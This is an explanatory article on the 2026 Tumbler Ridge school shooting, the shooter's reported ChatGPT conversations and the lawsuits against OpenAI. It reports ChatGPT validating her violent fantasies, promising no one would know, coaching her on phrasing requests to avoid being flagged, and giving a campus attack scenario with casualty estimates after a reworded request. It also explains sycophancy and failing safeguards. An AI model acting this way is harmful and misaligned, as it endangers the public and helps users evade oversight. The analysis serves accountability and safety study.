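# The 2026 Tumbler Ridge school shooting and the shooter's use of ChatGPT

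## The attack of 10 February 2026

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northeastern British Columbia, Canada, and then shot herself. Two died at home and six at the local secondary school. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned her account the previous June over violent conversations but had not told the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

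Bereaved families, survivors and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. Global News, in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, counted 37 claims against the company and Altman by September 2026. Both sides agree that OpenAI banned the account and did not alert police at the time, but they disagree about what its staff could tell from the conversations in June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, while OpenAI says its reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold at the time for reporting a user. The lawsuits also raise the questions of how far ChatGPT's replies contributed to the killings and whether a company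 can owe damages for them.

### The town and the school

Tumbler Ridge had 2,399 residents at the 2021 census. It began in 1981 as a coal-mining community and has since added tourism and wind power, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The mayor, Darryl Krakowka, said the town was like "one big family". Its medical clinic provides only primary care, and the nearest emergency room is in Dawson Creek, about 120 kilometres away. On the day of the attack, an air ambulance crew came from Grande Prairie in neighbouring Alberta, about 200 kilometres away.

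Tumbler Ridge Secondary School is a public school for grades 7 to 12, with students from about age 12. It had 191 students in the 2025–26 school year. Van Rootselaar was a former student.

### The course of the attack

Published times for the attack differ by an hour. Tumbler Ridge is on Mountain Time, but the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town and is investigating the attack, uses Pacific Time in the region, as Global News explained in a correction. The first call from the school is therefore listed as 1:20 p.m. in police statements and 2:20 p.m. in most local accounts. Times from here on are in Mountain Time.

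By then Van Rootselaar had already killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home, about a kilometre and a half from the school. The police learned of these deaths only after they had reached the school. *A timeline of how the Tumbler Ridge shootings unfolded* (CFJC Today, 2026) puts the call reporting them at 2:47 p.m., after a "young female" had alerted a neighbour.

Van Rootselaar drove from the house to the school in an SUV. Someone reported an erratic driver who had hit a snowbank and then driven on in a damaged vehicle from the Van Rootselaar home. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes that report, drawing on heavily redacted RCMP search warrant applications that a group of news organisations went to court to obtain. The FBI has since alleged that Van Rootselaar did not know how to drive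 and that an American acquaintance, James Cody Bryant, helped her start the car.

That allegation comes from the criminal complaint against Bryant, the document that opens a criminal case in the United States. Its contents are allegations until proven. It also gives the fullest public account of what happened inside the school, because Joseph Rico, the FBI agent who swore it, describes the school's security footage. According to Rico's account, as summarised in The Canadian Press's *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026), Van Rootselaar came in through a side entrance and began shooting at students and staff. One victim died in a stairwell and five in the library. She then threw an explosive device, which left blast marks near the library and the computer room, and fired at several locked doors that kept her out of other parts of the building. An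 alarm had told students to close the doors, and some had pushed tables against them.

The first officers arrived within two minutes of the call, according to the B.C. RCMP statement *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026). The shooting was still going on, and shots came towards them as they approached. They went in and within minutes found Van Rootselaar dead from what appeared to be a self-inflicted injury. The Rico complaint, drawing on the footage, says she retreated into an empty room after the police entered the building and shot herself there. No court has tested the complaint, but its account of the police entry and the suicide agrees with what the RCMP said in February.

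Officers moved more than 100 students and staff to a community centre. At about 3:15 p.m. the RCMP sent an emergency alert asking residents to stay where they were, and it lifted the alert at 6:45 p.m. For part of the day the police were unsure how many attackers there were. MacMahon and Holliday trace the confusion to the different names Van Rootselaar had used before and after her gender transition. The next day the RCMP said it believed she had acted alone. That remained the official position until October, when US prosecutors charged Bryant with conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country.

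### The dead and the injured

B.C. RCMP's *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) names the eight people Van Rootselaar killed. At the house, she killed her mother, Jennifer Jacobs, 39, who also used the surname Strang, and her half-brother, Emmett Jacobs, 11. At the school, she killed Zoey Benoit, Ticaria Lampert, Kylie Smith and Abel Mwansa, all 12; Ezekiel Schofield, 13; and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, a 39-year-old education assistant.

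Eight victims died, as did the shooter, Van Rootselaar. Some early reports give nine victims because *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (B.C. RCMP, 2026), published on the first evening, reported six people dead inside the school besides the shooter, two dead at a residence, and one more who had died on the way to hospital. That last victim had actually survived and was one of the two taken to hospital by air ambulance. The RCMP corrected its report the following day.

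The number of injured is usually given as 27, but only two of them, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, were shot. About 25 others went to the town's clinic for assessment, where medical staff found no discernible physical injuries, according to an RCMP statement of 11 February. The figure is therefore closer to the number of people who received medical attention than to the number who were physically hurt. The 19-year-old left hospital on 16 February. The 12-year-old, who was wounded in the head and neck, had several operations and left intensive care in April. She went home from hospital in October with a permanently disabling brain injury.

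*Here's what we know about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia* (Saltman, Danaher and colleagues) called the attack one of the worst school shootings in recent Canadian history. It was the deadliest mass shooting in Canada since April 2020, when a gunman murdered 22 people in Nova Scotia, and the deadliest school shooting there since 1989, when a man killed 14 women at the École Polytechnique, an engineering school in Montreal.

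### The shooter

Jesse Van Rootselaar was born on 4 August 2007 and was 17 when OpenAI banned her account and 18 at the time of the attack. She generally went by her mother's surname, Strang, and was estranged from her father, Justin Van Rootselaar. Her parents disputed custody of the children, and between 2010 and 2015 the family moved several times between Newfoundland and western Canada. She left school at about 14. Police had come to the home several times over her mental health, and she had spent time in hospital.

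Van Rootselaar was a trans woman. After the attack, social media users spread unfounded claims about violence by transgender people. Some posts and news reports carried photographs of an unrelated woman in Ontario, whom the RCMP cleared in *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The RCMP is still investigating the motive.

### ChatGPT, usage policies and account bans

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which OpenAI first trains on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI then trains the model further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The model generates a new reply to each message, and employees do not normally read these replies. But OpenAI stores a signed-in user's conversations with the account, so it can review them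 later if something draws its attention.

ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's usage policy, which forbids, among other things, using the company's products for threats or violence. There are too many conversations for people to read, so OpenAI relies on automated systems to flag possible breaches. A member of staff can then review a flagged conversation and decide what to do.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of Van Rootselaar, then 17. A ban is the heaviest penalty within the company's own service. It closes the account, so the user can no longer sign in or continue the conversations in it, but it has no legal force. A ban does not in itself inform the police, a parent or a doctor, so nobody outside the company had any reason to know about this one. Reporting a user to the police is a separate step, called a referral. A ban also does not guarantee that the person stays away, and Van Rootselaar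 went on to use a second account.

### Timeline

The entries for spring and August 2025 rest on allegations in court filings.

- Spring 2025: Van Rootselaar tells ChatGPT that she thinks about committing mass violence, according to a complaint that Johnson (2026) quotes in *‘Barbie with a body count’*.
- June 2025: OpenAI bans her first account and does not tell the police; she later opens a second.
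- August 2025: She discusses possible targets with Bryant online, according to the FBI.
- 10 February 2026: She kills eight people and herself.
- 11 February 2026: The RCMP corrects the number of victims from nine to eight.
- Spring 2026: Altman writes a letter of apology to the people of Tumbler Ridge.
- 29 April 2026: Families of victims sue OpenAI.
- 2 September 2026: Thirty more plaintiffs join the litigation.
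- September 2026: British Columbia sues OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California.
- September 2026: The American magazine *Mother Jones* publishes the first of two articles on the ChatGPT conversations; the second follows in November.
- 6 October 2026: US authorities announce the arrest of Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, as Holliday (2026) reported in *‘I shot them’*.
- 13 October 2026: A judge in Seattle denies Bryant bail.
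- 24 November 2026: The Canadian Press, in *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C.* (2026), reports that Bryant's lawyers are seeking release before a trial expected in 2027.
- 3 December 2026: US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley orders the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations in the civil cases.
- 8 December 2026: The unsealed complaints, which quote those conversations, become public.

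## What the shooter and ChatGPT wrote to each other

Van Rootselaar discussed mass violence with ChatGPT on two accounts, one before OpenAI's ban in June 2025 and one after it. The public has seen only parts of these conversations, mainly through two magazine articles and the complaints against OpenAI. In these excerpts, ChatGPT reassures her about violent thoughts, writes violent scenarios with her and sometimes gives her practical help. The plaintiffs selected the excerpts in the complaints, and the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI says the excerpts leave out many refusals.

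### How the conversations became public

Soon after the attack in February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account eight months earlier over scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI later confirmed this, as Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) recounts. OpenAI was vaguer in a February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, writing that it had closed the account after "detecting a violation of our usage policy". It also acknowledged the second account but did not disclose its contents.

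The first lawsuits were filed before any of the messages were public. In March, the mother of Maya Gebala, the wounded 12-year-old, alleged that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack and had described "other historical acts of violence" as precedents, according to The Canadian Press' *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting* (2026). The families who sued in California in April called ChatGPT a defective product that neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help, Michigan Public (2026) reported. One of their complaints alleged that her first account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

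When she announced British Columbia's lawsuit on 21 September, Attorney General Niki Sharma said the provincial government had no access to the messages either (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Three days later *Mother Jones* published the first account of what was in them. Its author, Mark Follman, the magazine's national affairs editor, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history on both accounts and had spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. The Canadian Press (2026) pointed out in *‘Horrifying’* that the *Mother Jones* article does not identify his sources. In November, Follman (2026) told the story again in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* for The Tyee, a news site in British Columbia.

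*Mother Jones* published a second article in November, this time about weapon accessories. Sharma called it "deeply disturbing" on 19 November, according to *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026). Several outlets then repeated the findings, attributing them to "a new media report". *GVPanorama*, a newsletter on gun violence, links the findings to the original *Mother Jones* article (Armed with Reason, 2026).

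The plaintiffs had meanwhile quoted the conversations at length in amended complaints, but those passages were blacked out in the first public versions. A judge ordered the complaints unsealed, and they appeared on 8 December. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* reports that one is 90 pages long. The complaints include more of the wording than earlier reports did because the plaintiffs' lawyers could quote messages directly.

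### Before the ban

Conversations before June 2025 took place on the shooter's first account, and later ones on the second. Press reports do not date every exchange, so undated ones appear below where their content fits best.

Hopkins (2026), a newsletter writer, wrote in a social media post that the total in the court filing is nearly 29,000 messages over more than a year. The post is a weak source, but if the figure is right, Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT exchanged an average of at most about 80 messages a day.

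In spring 2025 Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she thought about "a mass casualty attack", torture and attacking the police. She wrote that she found it satisfying to imagine herself in the position of people who had done such things. ChatGPT allegedly answered that such thoughts are surprisingly common among people who don't plan to act on them. Johnson quotes the exchange from the unsealed complaints.

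That is reasonable as a general statement, because many people have violent thoughts that frighten them and it can help them to hear that they are not alone. But Van Rootselaar had not said that her thoughts frightened her, and she corrected the chatbot: "I'm not ashamed or scared of it, I enjoy it." She added that she sometimes thought about actually doing bad things and just hadn't. The next morning she asked whether it was normal to fantasise about being a terrorist. According to the complaint, ChatGPT called fantasies of terrorism, mass destruction and sadistic violence a "valid fantasy lane". The reply treated them as harmless, although she had already said that she sometimes considered acting on her thoughts.

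In another exchange, which Johnson does not date, she told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms and enjoyed playing with explosives, then discussed carrying out violence in the real world. ChatGPT allegedly answered, "You're not just thinking anymore, Jess. You're arming yourself". It told her that she had "bridged fantasy and reality" and that this was "not hypothetical", then wrote, "That's why it's dangerous. That's why it works so well in your head."

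In the quoted lines, ChatGPT does not tell her to stop, give up the weapons or talk to anyone. The reply can look like a warning because it contains the word "dangerous" and describes a move from thought to preparation, but its short, dramatic sentences read more like the narration of a thriller, and the last one explains the danger as part of the appeal. The passage is useful to the plaintiffs because OpenAI's own product described the user as arming herself. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew, because it does not by itself show that any employee read it.

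Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, a very large shopping centre in Alberta, and later wrote that she was going to do it. She also asked what would stop her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told her that it took this seriously, and wrote, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." She pointed out that it could not call the police because it was a bot. ChatGPT agreed that it could not act or call for help, and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know."

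ChatGPT correctly said that it could not phone the police, but its claim that no one would know was wrong, because OpenAI's staff can read flagged conversations. Van Rootselaar had named a real place she intended to attack and asked what would stop her, and the quoted answer gave her no reason not to go. Of all the quoted exchanges, this is the hardest to explain as fiction or a discussion of feelings.

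The mall exchange probably took place on the shooter's first account. According to The Canadian Press, Follman wrote in his September article that OpenAI had shut down one of the shooter's accounts because she sought advice on mass-killing scenarios with a "famous real-world mall as the target". The quoted phrase fits West Edmonton Mall but does not name it.

The complaint also describes conversations about other possible targets, including a high-rise in Calgary. Johnson mentions the building only briefly, but it shows that the shooter talked about more than one real place. Both places are in Alberta, hundreds of kilometres from Tumbler Ridge.

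### After the ban

According to Follman's reporting, Van Rootselaar logged on with her second account and told ChatGPT that her first had been banned. ChatGPT told her why the content had been flagged and advised her on wording her requests so that they would "never get flagged again". It also wrote: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he found the advice "quite astonishing".

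ChatGPT presumably knew only what she had told it about the ban, so its explanation is not evidence of OpenAI's reasons. But if the report is accurate, ChatGPT's advice helped a banned user avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Her message also left a written admission on the second account that she had been banned and had come back. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged that account, and he still had no answer in September.

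She also asked repeatedly how people online would see her after a mass shooting. In one exchange around her 18th birthday in August 2025, about six months before the attack, she asked whether people would idolise her for being a female shooter, for the scale of an attack, or for the notoriety of mass violence. ChatGPT allegedly went along with the idea and described the fans she would have. Johnson reports the exchange from the complaint, and Follman separately found talk of becoming notorious in the media and online. According to the FBI, she was also discussing possible targets with Bryant that August.

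She asked about her own fame more than once, which suggests more than idle curiosity. ChatGPT described admirers, which gave her the reward she was asking about. It could have answered instead that most attackers are soon forgotten, or that the families of the dead would remember her best.

ChatGPT also wrote violent stories for her, according to the complaint that Global News describes. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports from the amended filings that the shooting was a scenario she had played out dozens of times with the chatbot. That wording leaves unclear whether she had rehearsed dozens of school shootings or dozens of mass shootings in various settings. The difference matters because someone who keeps returning to an attack on a school is closer to a plan than someone whose stories change setting. Follman also saw lengthy fantasies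 about mass killings. He said that she had uploaded graphic images of self-harm and of deadly violence to others, and that all of this was "churning in these accounts".

Violent fiction is ordinary, and a chatbot that refused to write any would be of little use to a crime novelist. These stories are different because the same user had said that she enjoyed thinking about mass murder, had access to guns and was going to attack a mall. A request for a story would not by itself have given ChatGPT all this information, and how much of the earlier conversation it could use depends on how the system works.

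In one exchange in Follman's September article, Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT for a fictional scenario about an attack on a college campus, and it declined. She changed the request slightly, and it then produced the scenario. The answer included information about carrying out a shooting. It discussed how well a particular firearm would work indoors and estimated how many people an attacker could hit.

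*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises the second *Mother Jones* article's allegation that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. The amended complaint that CBS News describes contains a similar allegation. Armed with Reason quotes a sentence from *Mother Jones* stating that, in the same period, she used ChatGPT to discuss homemade explosives, suicide and fantasies about mass shootings.

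Some retellings exaggerate this allegation. The headline in Armed with Reason says ChatGPT helped her build "3D-Printed Weapons". IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the lawsuits, goes further and says ChatGPT told her how to make a 3D-printed gun. Joveski and CBS News describe accessories, a narrower claim that is safer to rely on. Advice about making a part does not show that she used it on 10 February.

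### The day of the attack

Van Rootselaar was still using ChatGPT on the day she killed eight people. Follman reported that her last exchanges, on the second account, were about when in the school day shootings happen and the timing of past high-profile shootings. The unsealed court documents also cover that day. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) lists that day's exchanges first, under a heading about the chatbot's "advice".

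Whether ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar "advice" depends on the exact exchange. Recommending an hour to attack would be help with a crime, while listing the times of well-known attacks would be historical information that newspapers also print. She could still have used such a list to choose a time, and a question about timing is more practical than most of what she had asked about fame or fantasy. But if she asked only about past attacks, that message did not directly say she was about to act. Her earlier messages would have made the question alarming.

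### Four kinds of reply

The quoted replies fall into four kinds: emotional validation, shared fantasy, information about past attacks, and practical advice. Several exchanges contain more than one.

| Subject | Date and account | What ChatGPT did, as reported | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent thoughts | Spring 2025, first | Reassured her | Emotional validation | Johnson |
| Access to weapons | Undated | Called it dangerous, in a tone that dramatised it | Emotional validation, shared fantasy | Johnson |
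| West Edmonton Mall | Undated, probably first | Told her it would not report her | Emotional validation | Johnson |
| Avoiding flags | After June 2025, second | Helped | Practical advice | Vennavally-Rao |
| Fame as a shooter | About August 2025, second | Went along | Shared fantasy | Johnson |
| College campus scenario | After the ban, second | Refused, then helped | Shared fantasy, practical advice | Vennavally-Rao |
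| Weapon accessories | Months before the attack | Helped | Practical advice | Joveski |
| Timing of past shootings | 10 February 2026, second | Answered | Information about past attacks | Vennavally-Rao |

Emotional validation could have done harm by making Van Rootselaar's thoughts seem more acceptable to her, or by replacing a conversation with someone who might have been alarmed, but it gave her no new ability. Its influence is hard to prove because nobody can know what she would have done without it. Practical advice is in principle easier to connect to an attack, because investigators can compare what the chatbot told her with what she did.

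Information about past attacks is the kind she could most easily have found elsewhere, and it matters mostly for what her questions revealed about her. Shared fantasy is the hardest kind to judge, because a story about a shooting may be an outlet, a rehearsal or just a story. The campus exchange shows that such a story can also contain practical information.

### What the excerpts can and cannot establish

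There is little reason to think the quotations are invented. OpenAI holds the original conversations and could immediately expose a false quotation, and lawyers who misquote a document to an American federal court risk penalties. OpenAI's objection in its answer was that the plaintiffs had "selectively" quoted and characterised the conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the technology site TechCrunch noted that the company's defence does not necessarily deny the chatbot's underlying conduct.

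Selection is still a serious problem, because the plaintiffs want to show that ChatGPT encouraged a killer and their lawyers had good reason to choose the worst passages. If Hopkins's total is right, even a few hundred quoted messages would be a very small part of the record. Johnson's quotation of ChatGPT's reply about the mall has an ellipsis between "I'm taking this seriously" and "I'm not calling the cops". The missing words could be more of the same, or they could be a plea to reconsider, which would make the reply read quite differently.

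The *Mother Jones* articles and the complaints agree on several points, including the mass-shooting fantasies, the interest in notoriety and the help with weapon accessories. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on the same conversations and Follman's undisclosed sources may overlap with the people involved in the lawsuits. Still, it shows that his September article was broadly right about what the accounts contained, when some officials were still treating it as unconfirmed. David Eby, the leader of British Columbia's governing party, said then that criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate.

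The court has also allowed redactions of specific guidance for making explosives or other weapons, and of references to living third parties. There are good reasons for both, but the first also hides much of the evidence about practical advice, so the public can judge ChatGPT's tone far better than the usefulness of its help. Readers of the unsealed complaints cannot tell whether a hidden passage gave the shooter working instructions, garbled ones, or something she could have found in minutes with a search engine.

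The full logs, which could settle many of these points, are not yet public. They are attached to the complaint of the British Columbia plaintiffs, who had them by December. Sharma said OpenAI had refused to share them in September. The judge told the parties to confer about the logs within seven days and to file any request to seal them within 14, Bot Mutiny reported. The RCMP may also have them. When asked in September whether police had seen the conversations, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark replied that every company that had received a request for information had complied.

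Even the full logs would not let a reader cleanly separate fantasy from planning. Van Rootselaar wrote that she sometimes thought about doing bad things and "just" hadn't, which describes fantasy with a qualification. She also wrote that she was going to attack a mall, which states an intent, but she did not do it. Her later questions about fame could have come from a daydreamer or from someone who had already decided. Knowing how it ended makes every message look like a step towards 10 February, but someone reading the messages in June 2025 would have had to judge them without that knowledge.

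A named target, a claim to have weapons and a stated intention are each more worrying signs of planning than a violent story. All three appear in the excerpts, but it is less clear whether they appeared together. Johnson reports the talk of weapons and the talk of the mall as separate exchanges, and the time between them is not public. If they came days apart on the same account, someone who read the whole account would have seen much more cause for alarm than someone who read any one conversation.

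### Refusals and OpenAI's answer

Follman said that ChatGPT sometimes pushed back or refused to engage. In its request to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. These passages became public only on 7 December, though OpenAI had filed the request weeks earlier, according to IT之家.

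If the second figure is right, the April claim that ChatGPT did not direct the shooter to real-world help cannot be literally true. The spring 2025 excerpts would also read differently, because ChatGPT may have suggested seeing a professional shortly before or after the reassurance that the plaintiffs quote. OpenAI's figures do not show where in the conversations the 500 suggestions appeared. Recommending therapy in a conversation about low mood would not address the concerns raised by the exchange about the mall.

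The number of refusals is also hard to interpret. If Hopkins's figure of nearly 29,000 messages counts both sides of the conversation, 1,800 refusals would be about one reply in eight. If it counts only the shooter's messages, the rate would be about one in 16. Many of her messages may have been harmless, so the share of dangerous requests that ChatGPT refused would be more useful. The count also doesn't show whether she later got what she had asked for. In the campus exchange, ChatGPT refused once and then supplied the content, and Follman found that she got around other refusals too. Each of those refusals would still add to OpenAI's total.

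The more than 1,800 refusals may even help the plaintiffs. They suggest that the shooter kept asking for things ChatGPT treated as forbidden, and the plaintiffs can ask why OpenAI did not ban the shooter more than once. OpenAI can reply that the refusals show its safeguard working, and that ChatGPT refuses requests for many reasons besides violence.

The plaintiffs also allege that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI says the opposite happened. It says she received a series of "safe-completion" responses, its term for answers that stay within its safety rules but are not necessarily outright refusals. According to OpenAI, she then wrote that she did not like the newer version and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

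A fall that steep would suggest that she found the newer version less willing to give her what she wanted. It would also mean that most of the exchanges took place before the change, and that some of her later conversations may be on another company's service. The remaining messages could still include her most dangerous questions, and Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT on the day of the attack to ask about the timing of school shootings.

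## Why ChatGPT kept answering

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times, but according to published accounts it also gave her practical information that it should have withheld under the company's own rules. ChatGPT had several safeguards, and each of them could fail. In 2025 OpenAI publicly acknowledged some of the ways they had failed, including replies that flattered users and safeguards that weakened in long conversations. The excerpts fit some of these weaknesses well, but without the full logs, whether others played a part remains conjecture.

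### From message to reply

ChatGPT's tendency to refuse certain requests comes mainly from its training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by other models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several measures, or reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it.

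These aims can conflict. A refusal may score well for safety and badly for user satisfaction, so the weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how readily the model refuses. Training also gives the model tendencies rather than fixed rules, so it can refuse a request one day and answer a similar one the next.

OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* explains that, as a second layer of protection, separate programs called classifiers check ChatGPT's replies and block those that go against its safety training. The blocking is stricter for minors and for people who have not signed in. Human reviewers also check flagged conversations. The company admitted that some content had got past these filters, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

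ChatGPT is also meant to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line in the United States or Britain, and to an international directory of helplines elsewhere. The August 2025 post described no equivalent for people who wanted to hurt others, only the human review. Van Rootselaar talked about both suicide and killing. OpenAI counts more than 500 times that ChatGPT recommended professional help. Most of these recommendations may have come in conversations about her own distress, which would explain why the quoted exchanges about attacks contain none.

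### The model and its rules in 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made GPT-5 the default model in its place in August 2025. The conversations on the first account ended in June 2025, so they were probably with GPT-4o, unless Van Rootselaar had chosen another model. The second account covers GPT-4o's last weeks as the default and the GPT-5 period that followed.

OpenAI published the April 2025 edition of its rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), about two months before the ban. The *Model Spec* prohibited ChatGPT from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that were illicit or could harm people. Where information had both harmful and legitimate uses, ChatGPT was to give neutral facts, without instructions, calculations or strategic advice that could increase the harm. This restriction applied even if the user asked out of historical interest.

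The rules barred extreme gore except in creative, historical, scientific and news contexts. A story about a massacre could therefore be acceptable, but not if it contained usable instructions.

Under the rules, the model was also supposed to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous, and not to judge the user. OpenAI acknowledged that people could take advantage of this. In its example, ChatGPT should refuse to help a shoplifter but should tell a shopkeeper how to deter shoplifting, even though a thief could use that answer too. The company classed such cases as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model, and left them to its usage policies and to action against the user's account.

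That division of labour makes sense for questions about shoplifting, because a model that treated every user as a suspect would be useless to honest shopkeepers. But it depended on OpenAI being able to remove users who abused the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account, but she came back on another one.

The assumption of good intentions also does not explain the exchange about West Edmonton Mall, because a request is not ambiguous when the person making it writes that she is going to carry out a shooting.

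### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The April 2025 rules discouraged it. Under them, the model was not supposed to say yes to everything and could politely push back. In the same month, OpenAI released an update that made the problem worse.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. By its own account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw the problem over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

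OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked useful on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so the signal pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

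OpenAI's standard tests of the new version gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its safety tests at the time focused on malicious users seeking harmful help, so a model that encouraged a troubled user could pass them.

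Any connection between this episode and Van Rootselaar is conjecture. She told ChatGPT about her violent thoughts in spring 2025, but the press accounts give no exact date, and the faulty version was available for only about five days.

The broader tendency towards sycophancy is a better explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, so withdrawing the update did not solve the whole problem. In a separate post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In the excerpts, ChatGPT similarly kept validating Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies after she said she enjoyed them, and it played along with her questions about fame. The Canadian Press, citing *Mother Jones*, reports that ChatGPT suggested a way around its own limits, which the same tendency may also explain.

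The exchange about fame took place in about August 2025, close to the switch to GPT-5, which OpenAI says was less sycophantic. The date is too approximate to establish which model replied. If it was GPT-5, the reply would show that the improvement had not extended to this kind of conversation.

### Long conversations and memory

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges. It said that as a conversation grew, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period.

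ChatGPT probably kept answering partly because it bases each reply on the conversation so far. In a long exchange, that includes many messages from the user and many of the model's own answers. If those answers are dark or intimate in tone, another reply in the same tone becomes more likely.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI later said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer and more difficult conversations. Outside experts reviewed over 1,800 replies and found that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. These tests covered mental health, including suicide and emotional dependency, so they don't measure how either model handled a user who talked about killing other people.

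Whether this weakness affected Van Rootselaar's conversations depends on how long each one was. The reported total of nearly 29,000 messages might come from a few enormous conversations or thousands of short ones, and only the first would fit OpenAI's description. The campus exchange suggests that a long conversation was not always necessary, since one slight change to the request was enough to get an answer.

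ChatGPT also has a memory feature that lets it refer to a user's earlier conversations. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) noted that memory makes consistent safeguards harder to maintain. OpenAI had said in a May post that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. With memory, ChatGPT can adapt its replies to a user's tastes, including ones it should not encourage.

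Losing context between conversations is also dangerous. If a user mentions an intention to kill in one conversation and asks a practical question in another, the question may look innocent on its own. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond consistently across separate conversations, and the example it gave was suicide.

In one quoted reply, ChatGPT called Van Rootselaar "Jess". It could have taken the name from the same conversation, her account details or its memory of earlier conversations, so this is only weak evidence that it was using memory. Her second account presumably started without the history of the first. ChatGPT may therefore have had less material for personalised flattery, but it would also have had no access to what she had said about attacking a mall.

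### Fiction and play

A chatbot usually has to determine from the words alone whether a violent request is about fiction or real life. OpenAI's rules therefore limited what the answer could contain. A fictional setting could justify a violent scene but not practical instructions.

By that standard, ChatGPT failed to follow OpenAI's existing rules when it answered the campus scenario. The April 2025 rules prohibited calculations and strategic advice, which would cover the answer's estimate of casualties. An October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) added the principle that its models should never facilitate acts of violence. Under either edition, ChatGPT should have left out the practical parts, whether or not it wrote the story.

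The violent stories in the complaints are harder to assess. If CBS News is right that Van Rootselaar played out a shooting with ChatGPT dozens of times, the repetition was a warning sign, even if each story was within the rules. A filter that checks one reply at a time would miss that repetition, though someone reading through the account would probably notice it.

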